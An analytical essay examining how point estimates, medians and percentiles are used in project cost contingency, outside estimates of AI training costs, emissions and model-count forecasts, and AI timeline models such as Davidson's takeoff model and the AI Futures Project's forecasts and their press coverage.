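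More generous budgets for each item make an overrun less likely but raise the average cost. They also give managers more to spend. Bitten and Hunt compare this to drivers who go faster once they have antilock brakes. In their example, a project manager uses spare funds for an additional test, which may be sensible but leaves nothing to cover an overrun elsewhere.

Some project management experts blame deliberate padding instead. Kujawski and colleagues say this doesn't match their experience of research and complex engineering projects. *Evaluation of the Risk Analysis and Cost Management (RACM) Model* (Goldberg and Weber, 1998) reproduces another reply, from the Lockheed team. They argued that if managers had been padding their estimates, the padding should have prevented the many overruns that occurred.

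Goldberg and Weber evaluated Lockheed's cost model for the Pentagon. They call its assumption that managers never underspend a strong one, and it is probably too strong for most organisations. If managers return some of their savings, the chance of staying within budget will be somewhere between the two columns of the table. Determining exactly where requires data from spending records, which a simulation can't provide.

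Savings can stay with a project even after an early launch, as they did with IMAP. NASA moved the mission's $22.2 million of unused development reserves into its operations budget. A little over half covered cost increases that the project had already identified, and the rest went into its operating reserves, so none of it paid for Orion's overruns.

The usual remedy is to keep contingency away from the people who run individual tasks. Kujawski and colleagues recommend giving each manager a reasonable budget and keeping a reserve that the project as a whole controls and reallocates as risks change. Goldberg and Weber describe a similar reserve, which managers can use only if they absolutely need it. NASA holds money at headquarters, a level above the project. The National Academies' *Powering Science* (2017) explains that if a project finishes within its 50th-percentile budget, the reserve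 between the 50th and 70th percentiles remains unallocated.

How much to hold back depends on the portfolio. In Bitten and Hunt's mixed portfolio, with budgets at the 70% level, most measures were best when projects received funding at the 40% or 50% level. The exception was the share of missions breaching the congressional threshold, which kept rising as projects received less. For a portfolio of identical missions, they preferred budgets at the 55% level and funding at the 40% level.

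Holding money centrally doesn't correct a curve that is wrong for other reasons. If the curve is too narrow because the analyst left out correlation between items, she can add it. She can also replace her judgement of the spread with the record of similar projects. In reference class forecasting, the analyst collects past projects of the same kind, looks at the distribution of their overruns, and adds a percentage to the new estimate according to how much risk of overrun the client will accept. This can correct the position of a curve as well as its width, because the past overruns include the cost of whatever the earlier estimators missed. It is hard, however, to find enough similar projects with accurate cost records. *The accuracy of hybrid estimating approaches* notes that there is little evidence of the method's accuracy, despite its growing use.

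## Estimates and projections of AI training cost

Accurate cost records are even scarcer for AI training runs, because few developers publish what they spent. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) gives outside estimates for 41 models, each among the ten largest by computing power when it was released. The team worked at Stanford University and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI.

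### The $40 million figure for GPT-4

The most expensive run on their list produced GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. They put its cost at $40 million. The hardware would have cost about $800 million to buy, but they charged the run only for the value the hardware lost during training, plus electricity. The hardware part of the cost is approximately:

value of one chip at the start of training × chip-hours ÷ 8,760 × 0.322

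A chip loses value at a yearly rate of 0.322 as newer chips offer more performance for the money, and a year has 8,760 hours. An Nvidia A100, for example, sold for $15,000 in 2020, or about $30,600 with its share of the server and network. A year after the chip became available, it would be worth about $22,200, so each hour of training would use up 82 cents of its value (calculated from the paper's factors).

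Cottier and colleagues also priced the runs at cloud rental rates, which gave costs about twice as high on average. They prefer the lower figures because leading developers usually own their chips or have private rental deals. DeepSeek-V3's $5.6 million figure assumes a rental price, so it is not directly comparable with GPT-4's $40 million.

The $40 million figure comes from a deterministic run. The team also estimated the full development cost of four models, including experiments and staff. Those estimates are medians of simulated draws, so the paper contains both kinds of point estimate.

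### An interval centred on the estimate

Cottier and colleagues estimated the uncertainty in training costs such as GPT-4's by giving each input a distribution, usually lognormal, and simulating the result. They then rescaled the simulated costs to have a median of 1. For models trained on GPUs, the standard type of AI chip, the 90% interval runs from 0.3 to 4 times the estimate, or $12 million to $160 million for GPT-4.

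This procedure places the $40 million point estimate at the 50th percentile by construction, and the appendix does not report its percentile among the unscaled draws. If the unscaled draws had a median of $60 million, for example, the point estimate would have been at about the 30th percentile, and the 90% interval would have been $18 million to $240 million. The reported interval after rescaling would still be $12 million to $160 million.

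Some of the inputs suggest that the actual gap is small. The ratio of server cost to chip cost has a 90% interval of 1.3 to 2.1, which gives a lognormal median of 1.65, and the team's single values for Nvidia chips range from 1.54 to 1.69. But most of the uncertainty comes from GPU prices, which the team considers accurate within a factor of two, and chip-hours, which it considers accurate within a factor of three. If these are 90% intervals, the two inputs alone give a range of about 0.27 to 3.7 times the central value, close to the published range, and chip-hours account for about 70% of the variance in log cost. The rank of the $40 million estimate before rescaling therefore depends mainly on whether the figure for GPT-4's chip-hours was a median. Other analysts can calculate this rank because the team published its simulation code.

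The interval also can't show whether the estimates are too low overall. Cottier and colleagues could compare their method with reported costs for only two models. Meta's OPT-175B cost $1.98 million according to its training log, but they estimated $0.7 million. The reported cost is at about the 91st percentile of a lognormal with the published width around their estimate. For BLOOM, an open model from a large research collaboration, they used the project's budget and energy use to work out a cost of about $1.2 million, which is at about the 70th percentile around their estimate of $0.8 million. Two models are too few to establish a bias, but both costs are higher than estimated, and the team acknowledges that its figures may be biased.

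### Experiments and staff time

Cottier and colleagues estimated the total computing for a model, including experiments and failed attempts, by multiplying the final run's computing by a lognormal factor with a 90% interval of 1.2 to 4. The factor's median is √(1.2 × 4), or about 2.2, which raises GPT-4's $40 million to roughly $90 million. Using the interval's arithmetic midpoint, 2.6, would give $104 million, but 2.6 is the 68th percentile of the factor's distribution. The lognormal also gives a 1.6% chance of a factor below 1, which is impossible because the total includes the final run.

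Newer evidence suggests larger factors. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares the estimated cost of final runs with total R&D compute spending at three companies. Final runs made up 9.6% of the total at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, giving factors of 10.4, 8.1 and 4.4. Even the smallest is at about the 97th percentile of Cottier and colleagues' distribution. The comparison isn't exact, because the companies' totals include basic research and models they never released. But an analyst estimating what a company must spend to stay competitive should probably use a factor above 2.2.

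In each of their 50,000 draws, Denain and Wu applied one rental price and one chip utilisation (the share of peak speed achieved) to all of a company's models, because they think these depend mostly on the market and the period. For pretraining, these two inputs alone make a total uncertain by a factor of about two in either direction. If each of ten equally expensive models had separate draws, the errors would partly cancel and the factor would fall to about 1.3.

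The same choice matters for staff costs. GPT-4 had 284 listed contributors, but outsiders don't know how much time each of them spent on it. Cottier and colleagues sampled workloads with a 90% interval of 5% to 80% of a full-time job "for each contributor", giving a median of 20%. The mean of that lognormal is about 29%, or 27% if no one can work more than full time. Their wording could describe either a separate draw for each person or one draw applied to everyone:

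| How workloads are drawn | Median total (full-time staff) | 90% interval | Rank of 57 staff (284 × 20%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One draw for everyone | 57 | 14–227 | 50% |
| A separate draw for each person | 81 | 73–89 | Almost 0% |

If each contributor's workload is drawn separately, the total follows the mean, as it does when a planner adds up many skewed cost items. This is the more natural reading of "for each contributor", but the resulting interval looks too narrow. Workloads differ from person to person, but an error in the analyst's estimate of the typical workload affects all 284 people. A better simulation would draw the typical workload first and then each person's workload around it.

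Base salary with taxes and benefits has a median of about $198,000 and hardly varies, while equity has a median of about $131,000 and varies a great deal. The two medians add up to $329,000, almost exactly the published median of $330,000 for total pay, because only equity is very uncertain.

### One billion dollars by the start of 2027

Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of leading training runs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, with a 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Starting from GPT-4's cost of $40 million, they projected that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. At 2.4 times a year, $40 million grows to $1.11 billion in 3.8 years.

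$1 billion is slightly below the median of the projection. Its percentile depends on how uncertain the starting cost is. In the table, the errors in the starting cost and the growth rate are assumed to be independent and lognormal.

| 90% interval for the starting cost | 90% interval for early 2027 ($ billions) | Rank of $1 billion | Mean ($ billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 0.55–2.3 | 40% | 1.2 |
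| 0.5 to 2 times $40 million | 0.41–3.0 | 43% | 1.3 |
| 0.3 to 4 times $40 million | 0.25–4.9 | 45% | 1.7 |

The choice of models affects the projection more than the uncertainty in the starting cost does. Google trains its models on its own TPU chips, whose cost outsiders can only estimate. When Cottier and colleagues left out the models with estimated TPU costs, their estimate of cost growth rose to about 3.0 times a year, with an interval of 2.4 to 3.7. The median projection would then be $2.6 billion, and $1 billion would fall to about the 7th percentile, even with a factor-of-two uncertainty in the starting cost.

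The growth interval also describes only the slope of the trend line. Individual models are scattered widely around that line, and publication date explains just 58% of the variation in log cost. If the 41 models were spread evenly over eight years, a typical model would be above or below the line by a factor of about five. The record cost rises in jumps, each time someone completes a more expensive run.

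The projection starts from GPT-4 because it had the highest cost estimate, but Google's Gemini Ultra was close behind at $30 million, with a 90% interval of 0.2 to 5 times that figure. If the errors in the two estimates are independent and lognormal, there is about a 41% chance that Gemini Ultra actually cost more. The true cost of the more expensive model then has a median of about $57 million, and GPT-4's $40 million estimate is at the 31st percentile. Starting from $57 million would raise the projection to $1.6 billion. However, the highest of 41 uncertain estimates is more likely than the others to be an overestimate, which is a reason to use a lower starting point.

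### Estimates published in 2025 and 2026

Epoch AI has since published 10th and 90th percentiles for the inputs used to estimate the training cost of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. The table shows the cost model's results for several choices of input and the percentile of each result, assuming the inputs are independent and lognormally distributed.

| Value used for every input | H100 chips | Days | Price per chip-hour | Cost ($ millions) | Percentile rank |
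|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 40,000 | 90 | $1.50 | 130 | 1% |
| Median | 63,000 | 122 | $2.12 | 392 | 50% |
| Arithmetic midpoint | 70,000 | 127.5 | $2.25 | 482 | 66% |
| 90th percentile | 100,000 | 165 | $3.00 | 1,188 | 99% |

Setting every input to its 90th percentile takes the cost past $1 billion, but only about 3% of draws would go that high.

Epoch AI gives a median cost of $490 million for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. It multiplies 246 million chip-hours by a rental price with a 90% interval of $1.90 to $2.20 per chip-hour. Uncertainty in the price alone would give a cost interval of $467 million to $541 million, with a median of $503 million. The $490 million estimate is less than 3% below that median, but it falls at about the 28th percentile because the interval is so narrow.

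The cost is uncertain even though the price range is narrow, because the chip-hours come from vague public statements by xAI, as Epoch AI acknowledges. If the chip-hours were uncertain by a factor of three, as in Cottier and colleagues' method, the 90% interval would run from about $170 million to $1.5 billion, with roughly a 15% chance that the run cost more than $1 billion. Epoch AI's other method, which adds depreciation and electricity, also gives $490 million. But both methods rely on the same estimate of how much computing xAI used, so their agreement does little to confirm that estimate, which is the most uncertain input.

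Newer models have not always cost more to train. Epoch AI found that OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's, although the company's projected spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

Poleg writes in *The price of the frontier* that, by July 2026, the cost of the most expensive run in Epoch AI's database had grown roughly tenfold since GPT-4. That suggests a record of about $400 million, compared with $740 million if costs had grown by 2.4 times a year. Tenfold growth in 3.3 years is about 2.0 times a year, at the bottom of Cottier and colleagues' interval. But the growth rate depends on the period measured. The increase from $40 million for GPT-4 to $490 million for Grok 4 was equivalent to 2.9 times a year, before adjusting for inflation.

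To reach $1 billion by the start of 2027, the record would have to grow by a factor of about 2.5 in six months. The projection therefore looks likely to be too high based on the published estimates, though not by an unusual amount given its uncertainty. The database covers only some models, so it may be missing a run that already cost $1 billion. Companies can afford such a run. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure across the whole company in the third quarter of 2026.

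The result also depends on what counts as training cost. With the median development factor of 2.2, the computing behind Grok 4, including experiments, would have cost about $1.1 billion. By that measure, AI developers arguably reached $1 billion in 2025.

### Central figures for emissions and model counts

Wang and colleagues estimate that training 5,227 models produced 60,000 tonnes of carbon emissions, with an uncertainty of 24,000 tonnes. They combine errors for poorly documented models using a square-root formula, which gives the width of the distribution but not the point estimate's position within it. Reporting the result as plus or minus a fixed amount places the estimate in the middle, much as rescaling did for GPT-4.

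The estimate could be far from the middle of the distribution if the emissions are skewed. Suppose each model's figure is the median of a lognormal distribution whose standard deviation equals its mean, which is within the 90–150% range that Wang and colleagues give for the poorly documented models. Each mean would then be 41% above its median, and the expected total would be about 85,000 tonnes, just above the top of the stated range. If the figures are means instead, the expected total is 60,000 tonnes. The gap between median and mean would be smaller for better-documented models.

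An uncertainty of 40% in the total is also large for so many models. If they all had equal emissions and independent errors of 100%, the uncertainty in the total would be only 1.4%. With just six such models, it would be about 40%, so either a few large models dominate the total or many models share the same errors.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) uses scenarios for its projections. Some AI laws apply only to models trained with more than a set number of calculations, and this forecast estimates how many notable models will pass such thresholds. By 2030, it projects 61 models above 10²⁶ calculations in a conservative scenario, 235 in a median one and 528 in an aggressive one. Three inputs differ between the scenarios:

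| Input in 2030 | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware for the largest training run | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models released per year | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Models close to the largest in size | 3 | 11 | 56 |

All three inputs are low in the conservative scenario and high in the aggressive one. Epoch AI says that low investment concentrated in a few models "isn't necessarily likely", and it assigns no percentile to the result. If the inputs were independent and equally influential, and each were at its 10th percentile, the conservative count would be at about the 1st percentile. The inputs probably compound less than this, because the number of models close to the largest hardly affects this count by 2030.

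Epoch AI also gives an 80% interval for each scenario, but these intervals reflect uncertainty only in the inputs that don't differ between scenarios, such as the length of training runs. The interval around the median scenario is therefore narrower than an 80% interval for the count itself. The median scenario may also differ from the median of a full simulation. Epoch AI cut the median investment for 2030 from about $300 billion to $200 billion after finding that the scenarios would need too much electricity. A full simulation could instead apply the electricity limit to every draw, which would lower the expensive draws without necessarily moving the median.

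*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts similar counts from the same database by running its model 1,000 times. For the end of 2026, its 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for the number of models above 10²⁶ calculations are 12, 24 and 38. Epoch AI's scenarios give about 10, 30 and 80 for the same date, so the lowest and highest are outside the paper's 90% interval. For the end of 2027, Epoch AI's median scenario gives 80 models, close to the paper's 95th percentile of 81.

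The disagreement may arise because Kumar and Manning's simulation omits some of their own uncertainty. They had two estimates of how much computing for AI would grow each year, by a factor of 3.4 or 6.3. They took a weighted average of about 4.1, giving the lower estimate three times as much weight, and added normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The lower estimate is at about the 8th percentile of that distribution, while the higher one is more than four standard deviations above the centre and would almost never occur. Using 3.4 in three quarters of the runs and 6.3 in the rest would have kept both possibilities.

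Kumar and Manning checked their model against the years 2020 to 2023, and all the observed counts fell within its 90% intervals. But they had fitted the model to data from 2017 to 2023, which includes the years they checked.

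## Forecasts of when AI milestones arrive

Kumar and Manning simulated how many large models would exist on a fixed date. Forecasting when an event will happen is harder, because in some draws it never happens.

### Davidson's takeoff model

In 2023, Tom Davidson of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy published a model of how soon AI could do all the cognitive work in the economy. The model starts from the computing that training such a system would take, with a median of about 10³⁶ calculations using 2022 algorithms. As the simulated years pass, companies buy more chips, and researchers improve the chips and the algorithms. AI systems that can already do some of the research speed up the rest.

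With Davidson's best guess for every input, a deterministic run gives full automation in about 2040. His Monte Carlo simulation gives these dates:

| 10th percentile | 20th | 50th | 80th | 90th | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2029.6 | 2032.7 | 2043.3 | 2070.3 | 2100 or later | 2051.5 |

Linear interpolation puts 2040 at about the 41st percentile, since it falls 7.3 years into the 10.6-year gap between the 20th and 50th percentiles. Because "about 2040" is rounded, the percentile could easily be three points higher or lower. Feedback loops and skewed inputs can both move a deterministic run away from the median, and this model has a strong feedback loop.

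The mean depends on how the simulation treats the 11% of draws that don't reach full automation before 2100, because they have no date to average. Joining the published percentiles with straight lines gives a mean of about 2053 if those draws count as 2100, and about 2047 if the simulation leaves them out. The published mean of 2051.5 is much closer to the first figure, so the simulation probably counts them as 2100, which makes the mean too early. If those draws reached full automation in 2150 on average, the mean would be 2057, and if even one never did, there would be no finite mean. The median is 2043.3 whether those draws reach full automation after 2100 or never do.

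A 2025 update raised the assumed growth of effective compute (training compute multiplied by improvements in algorithms) from about 2.5 times a year to 12 times, which alone moved the deterministic run to late 2034. A second change assumed that AI systems could already automate about 2.5% of AI research, which lowered the computing needed for full automation to 2 × 10³² calculations. With both changes, the date was late 2028, at about the 8th percentile of Davidson's original simulation.

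The update also gave a central scenario of 2027–28, an aggressive one of 2026 and a conservative one of 2035. The aggressive scenario combines fast growth with high estimates of what AI could already do, and the conservative one combines slow growth with low estimates. Like other stacked scenarios, these have no percentile rank until someone simulates the inputs together.

Davidson built on Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological-anchors report, which based the computing requirement on comparisons with the human brain and had a median of 2050. Other forecasters later reran her model, replacing some of her inputs with median answers from a forecasting tournament. A date produced this way may not match the median forecast of anyone in the tournament. Epoch AI's Direct Approach estimates the requirement from how language models improve with scale. Epoch AI considers the result closer to an upper bound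 than a best guess, so running a model with only that figure would give a date later than the median.

### The AI 2027 timelines model

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within about two years. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) describes the model behind the scenario's dates. The model forecasts when a "superhuman coder" will arrive, meaning an AI system that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but 30 times faster and much more cheaply.

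One version of the model extends a trend measured by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. METR's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes with a given success rate. Lifland's inputs were:

| Input | Median | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon at 80% success in early 2025 | 15 minutes | None |
| Horizon a superhuman coder needs | 10 years | 1 month to 1,200 years |
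| Time for the horizon to double | 4.5 months | 2.5 to 9 months |
| Extra time to become fast and cheap enough | 4 months | 0.5 to 30 months |
| Lead of companies' internal models over public ones | 1.2 months | 0.25 to 6 months |

A working year has 2,000 hours, so going from 15 minutes to ten years takes 16.3 doublings. At 4.5 months each, that is 73 months.

The model also branches on how the doubling time changes. Lifland gave a 45% chance that it stays constant (exponential growth), a 45% chance that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before (superexponential growth), and a 10% chance that each takes 10% longer. If doublings get faster, the same 16.3 doublings take 37 months. The model then shortens the wait further to account for AI systems speeding up AI research before they can do all of it.

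With every other parameter at its median, the model gives January 2027 on the superexponential branch and September 2028 on the exponential one. The two branches are equally likely, so neither is the obvious choice for a deterministic run. Ordered from slowest to fastest, the median of the three branches is the exponential one, which would make September 2028 the median-parameter date. Jurkovic gave exponential growth 50% and superexponential growth 40%, so with those probabilities the exponential branch would be both the most likely and the median.

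### Modes, medians and median-parameter dates

AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* distinguishes a milestone's modal year, median date and median-parameter date, and warns that the last two can differ significantly.

Lifland published modes and medians for two versions of the model, and revised both in May 2025:

| Version | Modal year | Median | 80% interval |
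|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon, April 2025 | 2026 | August 2027 | October 2025 to 2039 |
| Time horizon, May 2025 | 2027 | February 2029 | April 2026 to 2052 |
| Benchmarks and gaps, April 2025 | 2027 | December 2028 | December 2025 to after 2050 |
| Benchmarks and gaps, May 2025 | 2027 or 2028 | March 2030 | February 2026 to 2095 |

The April version of the time-horizon model has a median of August 2027. If the two dates calculated from median parameters, January 2027 and September 2028, come from that version, they fall on either side of its median. Interpolating on a log scale of time since March 2025 puts them at about the 40th and 60th percentiles. The middle of 2026, the modal year, is at about the 29th percentile.

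The benchmarks-and-gaps version starts from the date when AI systems reach expert scores on a set of AI research tasks, then adds the time needed to overcome seven remaining obstacles, such as working in large codebases or without quick feedback. Most of these times have lognormal distributions, and Lifland's medians add up to about 42 months at the 2024 rate of progress. Because lognormal distributions are skewed to the right, that sum would be well below the median total if the times were independent. Lifland and Jurkovic sample them with a positive correlation because they think the difficulties probably go together, and this brings the sum of the medians closer to the median total. The means add up to about 140 months if all seven times are treated as lognormal.

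After allowing for the model's possible mistakes, Lifland forecast a median of 2030, over a year later than the December 2028 median from the version he trusted more. Three professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch used the benchmarks-and-gaps version with their own inputs and got a median of 2032.

When the group began drafting *AI 2027* in January 2024, Kokotajlo's median for AGI (artificial general intelligence) was 2027. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, his median had moved to 2028 by publication, but his mode was still 2027. *Introducing AI 2027* also suggests treating the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that it is faster than 80% of the possibilities, so its dates would be at about the 20th percentile. Mid-2027 is at about the 30th percentile of Lifland's benchmarks-and-gaps distribution, by linear interpolation between the April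 dates.

### Criticism from Peter Johnson and titotal

Peter Johnson, an early critic, objected that lognormal doubling times assign a lot of probability to very early dates. The published intervals support his concern. In a tenth of Lifland's draws from the April version of the time-horizon model, a superhuman coder arrived before October 2025, half a year after publication. In the benchmarks-and-gaps version, the 80% interval for one of the doubling times runs from 0.5 to 18 months, so the horizon doubled in two weeks or less in a tenth of draws.

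The lognormal shape is only partly responsible for the early dates. Any distribution with an 80% interval of 2.5 to 9 months gives a 10% chance of a doubling time below 2.5 months. The shape affects how probability is spread within the interval, so a lognormal gives a 37% chance of a doubling time below four months, while a normal distribution with the same interval gives 24%. Someone who finds the early dates implausible therefore has to question Lifland's intervals as well as the shape he fitted to them.

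Lifland made several changes in May 2025 and credited Johnson with suggesting or inspiring all of them, but noted that Johnson did not necessarily endorse the result. The changes moved the median 18 months later in the time-horizon version and 15 months later in the other. The largest change made software progress harder as research accumulated, and accounted for 13 of the 18 months and 8 of the 15. None of the listed changes replaced the lognormal distributions.

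The pseudonymous blogger titotal published a longer critique in 2025. One of its main targets was the superexponential branch. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, even an infinite number of doublings takes only ten times as long as the first. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting value. The other inputs then have little effect:

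| Change to the inputs | Added delay, exponential | Added delay, superexponential |
|---|---|---|
| Required horizon of 1,200 years instead of 10 | 31 months | 4 months |
| Starting horizon of 15 seconds instead of 15 minutes | 27 months | 4 months |

These figures exclude the effect of AI on research speed. They help explain why Lifland and Jurkovic both had a median of 2027 in this version, even though Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder needed a horizon of only 1.5 months.

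Lifland replied that the chance of superexponential growth should depend on the starting horizon, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lower that chance. The May version of the model already had a schedule that made superexponential growth more likely as horizons got longer. This answers the objection to absurdly short starting horizons, but in the superexponential branch, very different requirements are still met at close to the same time.

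titotal also objected that the model lacked uncertainty ranges for some of the parameters that affected it most. The 10% figure, for example, was fixed in April. Lifland gave it a range in May, which moved each median by only a month. Widening an input often changes the tails much more than the median, so a small change in the median does not show that the range was unimportant.

The authors agreed with some of the criticisms and promised to correct their description of the model. They maintained that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility, and at first expected little change in their overall median. Lifland later said the corrections might move the median significantly. In July 2025, his median for AGI moved from 2031 to 2033, partly because of corrections to the model.

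Lifland and Jurkovic added a note in December 2025 about a programming error that had exaggerated how much AI would speed up research before the superhuman coder arrived. The error had made the median about nine months too early. No distribution in the model covered this kind of mistake, but Lifland allowed for it in his later personal median.

### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025, the group replaced both versions with the AI Futures Model. The new model still relates METR's time horizon to progress in AI, but it measures progress in effective compute instead of calendar time. It simulates how AI systems take over coding, and how coding, human researchers and experiments on chips combine to produce better software. It also replaces the either-or branch with a continuous parameter for how much easier or harder each doubling becomes.

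A deterministic run of the model with Lifland's median parameters gives December 2031 for a superhuman coder. The median of the model's simulations is about five years later than in the old time-horizon model, so it would be around the middle of 2032. The two dates are close because the new model has no alternative branches, of which a deterministic run could follow only one. The distribution is so wide that a gap of several months is only a few percentile points. The old median of August 2027 had fallen to the 9th percentile.

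The group traced most of the five-year shift to changes in the model:

| Cause | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before the superhuman coder arrives | 2 years |
| Slower growth in computing and staff | 1 year |
| Experiments require computing as well as labour | 1 year |
| New parameter estimates, mainly for the time horizon | 1 year |

This breakdown starts from January 2027, the old model's date under superexponential growth, because growth is also superexponential in the new model's median run. Starting from September 2028 instead would make the shift 3.25 years.

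The forecast still depends heavily on the parameter that replaced the branch. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises this sensitivity as extreme, since changing the parameter alone could move the date for automated coding from 2028 to 2049. METR argues that the time horizon is too poorly defined to determine the parameter and that direct estimates of how much AI speeds up work would give narrower ranges. Using his own inputs, Kokotajlo similarly found that replacing superexponential growth with exponential growth moved the automated-coding date from 2029 to 2034, although a doubling time of about four months would bring the exponential date back to 2030.

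Replacing the branch stops the median-parameter run from jumping between two dates, but it doesn't remove the disagreement about how time horizons will grow.

### What the newspapers compared

In January 2026, the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror reported that AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, had moved its forecast to a later date. The group objected that the newspapers had compared the mode of the old forecast with the date the new model gave when its parameters were set to their medians. The newspapers had also attributed the dates on the model's website to Kokotajlo, although the default settings used Lifland's parameters. The group acknowledged that it had not reported the new mode or the old medians very prominently, and it changed the website's default settings to Kokotajlo's.

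The newspapers' comparison moves the forecast for a superhuman coder from 2027 to December 2031, or about 4.5 years. The table compares this with the shifts in matching statistics. It treats a year given without a month as the middle of that year.

| Comparison | Old date | New date | Shift in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old mode with new median-parameter date | 2027 | December 2031 | 4.5 |
| Median-parameter dates, superexponential growth in both | January 2027 | December 2031 | 4.9 |
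| Median-parameter dates, old exponential branch | September 2028 | December 2031 | 3.25 |
| Simulated medians, from the old time-horizon version | August 2027 | About mid-2032 | 5 |
| Simulated medians, from benchmarks and gaps | December 2028 | About mid-2032 | 3.5 |
| Kokotajlo's own median for AGI | 2028 | December 2030 | 2.5 |
| Lifland's own median for AGI | 2031 | January 2035 | 3.5 |

Mixing the statistics only slightly distorted the newspapers' estimate of how far the model's results moved. Comparing matching statistics gives shifts of 3.25 to 5 years, while the newspapers' figure was 4.5. The mismatch explains at most about a quarter of the apparent shift.

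The comparison was much more misleading as a measure of how far Kokotajlo changed his mind. His own median for AGI moved by about 2.5 years, so roughly two of the 4.5 years came from comparing different statistics, different people's inputs and different milestones. An article about his change of mind should have said that his median had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030.

The group's record of its members' older medians also includes some converted from single probabilities. In 2018, Kokotajlo gave a 30% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2040, which the record lists as a median of "maybe" 2070. In early 2020, he gave a 40% chance by 2040, which it lists as a median of about 2050. Converting a single probability into a median requires an assumption about how wide the distribution is. Both conversions match a lognormal waiting time with a σ of about 1.6. With a σ of 1, the medians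 would have been about 2055 and 2046, and the apparent change between the two forecasts would have been nine years instead of 20.

### The 2026 updates

From January 2026, the group mostly forecast the arrival of an Automated Coder, a somewhat weaker milestone than a superhuman coder. A company has an Automated Coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

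AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both had shortened their median estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months, Kokotajlo to 4 and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo also now thought an Automated Coder would need a time horizon of one year instead of three. That change alone removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at four months each.

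According to AI Futures Project, the latest update, on 16 August 2026, added two ways to set the model's requirement for an Automated Coder, in addition to the time horizon. One extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue, and the other extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers' work.

AI Futures Project also gives a three-parameter version of the uplift method that is easy to check by hand. It assumes that uplift minus one, the part of the speed-up due to AI, doubles at a constant rate. Kokotajlo's median estimates are a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from August 2026, these median values give an arrival date of May 2028.

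The result is much more sensitive to a low current uplift than to a high one. Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 4 in an internal survey. Starting from that figure would bring the date forward by eight months, to September 2027. Kokotajlo regards 1.04 as roughly a lower bound, and starting there would delay the date by 23 months, to April 2030. If the current uplift were only slightly above 1, the first few doublings would barely be noticeable in anyone's work.

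The three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. The agreement is some evidence for those dates, because revenue and time horizons come from different data. But the same people chose the inputs for all three methods and the weights used to combine the results. The group acknowledges that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, and that Lifland looked at the results of the simple uplift model before choosing his uplift parameters.

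The third author, Brendan Halstead, stated his forecast as probabilities. With his inputs, the model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He found this too confident and reduced the chances to 60% and 80%. A lognormal distribution fitted to his two adjusted probabilities, with time measured from the date of the update, would have a median around the end of 2028.

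The dates quoted for an Automated Coder in 2026 therefore include several statistics:

| Date | Source of the date | Statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2028 | Kokotajlo, April | Median |
| Mid-2030 | Lifland, April | Median |
| May 2028 | Kokotajlo's three uplift inputs, August | Median-parameter run (calculated above) |
| January 2030 | Halstead, August | 60th percentile |
| January 2035 | Halstead, August | 80th percentile |
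| Mid-2027 | Progress at 75% of the pace in *AI 2027*, August | Single extrapolation |

The August update described the group's timelines as slightly shorter than before, so the April medians were still close to the group's views. The mid-2027 date is an extrapolation rather than a median. It comes from comparing events with the scenario and assuming that they continue at the same pace relative to it. The group's estimates of that pace ranged from about 70% to 90%, depending on the measures, and Kokotajlo calculated that a pace of 60% would give early 2028.

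### Forecasts with a condition attached

The August forecasts apply only if AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, without government action to slow it down. The group acknowledged that it had not been clear about this before. Some of its forecasters had explicitly assumed no such slowdown, while its supplementary material implied that the forecasts allowed for one. Part of any change between the April and August medians could therefore reflect a change in what was being forecast.

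Removing a condition from a forecast can move its median even if views about the technology stay the same. Suppose there is a 25% chance that governments or companies slow development enough to rule out an Automated Coder before January 2030. Halstead's conditional chance of 60% would become an overall chance of 60% × 0.75 = 45%. January 2030 would move from the 60th percentile to the 45th, and the median would move from before that date to after it.

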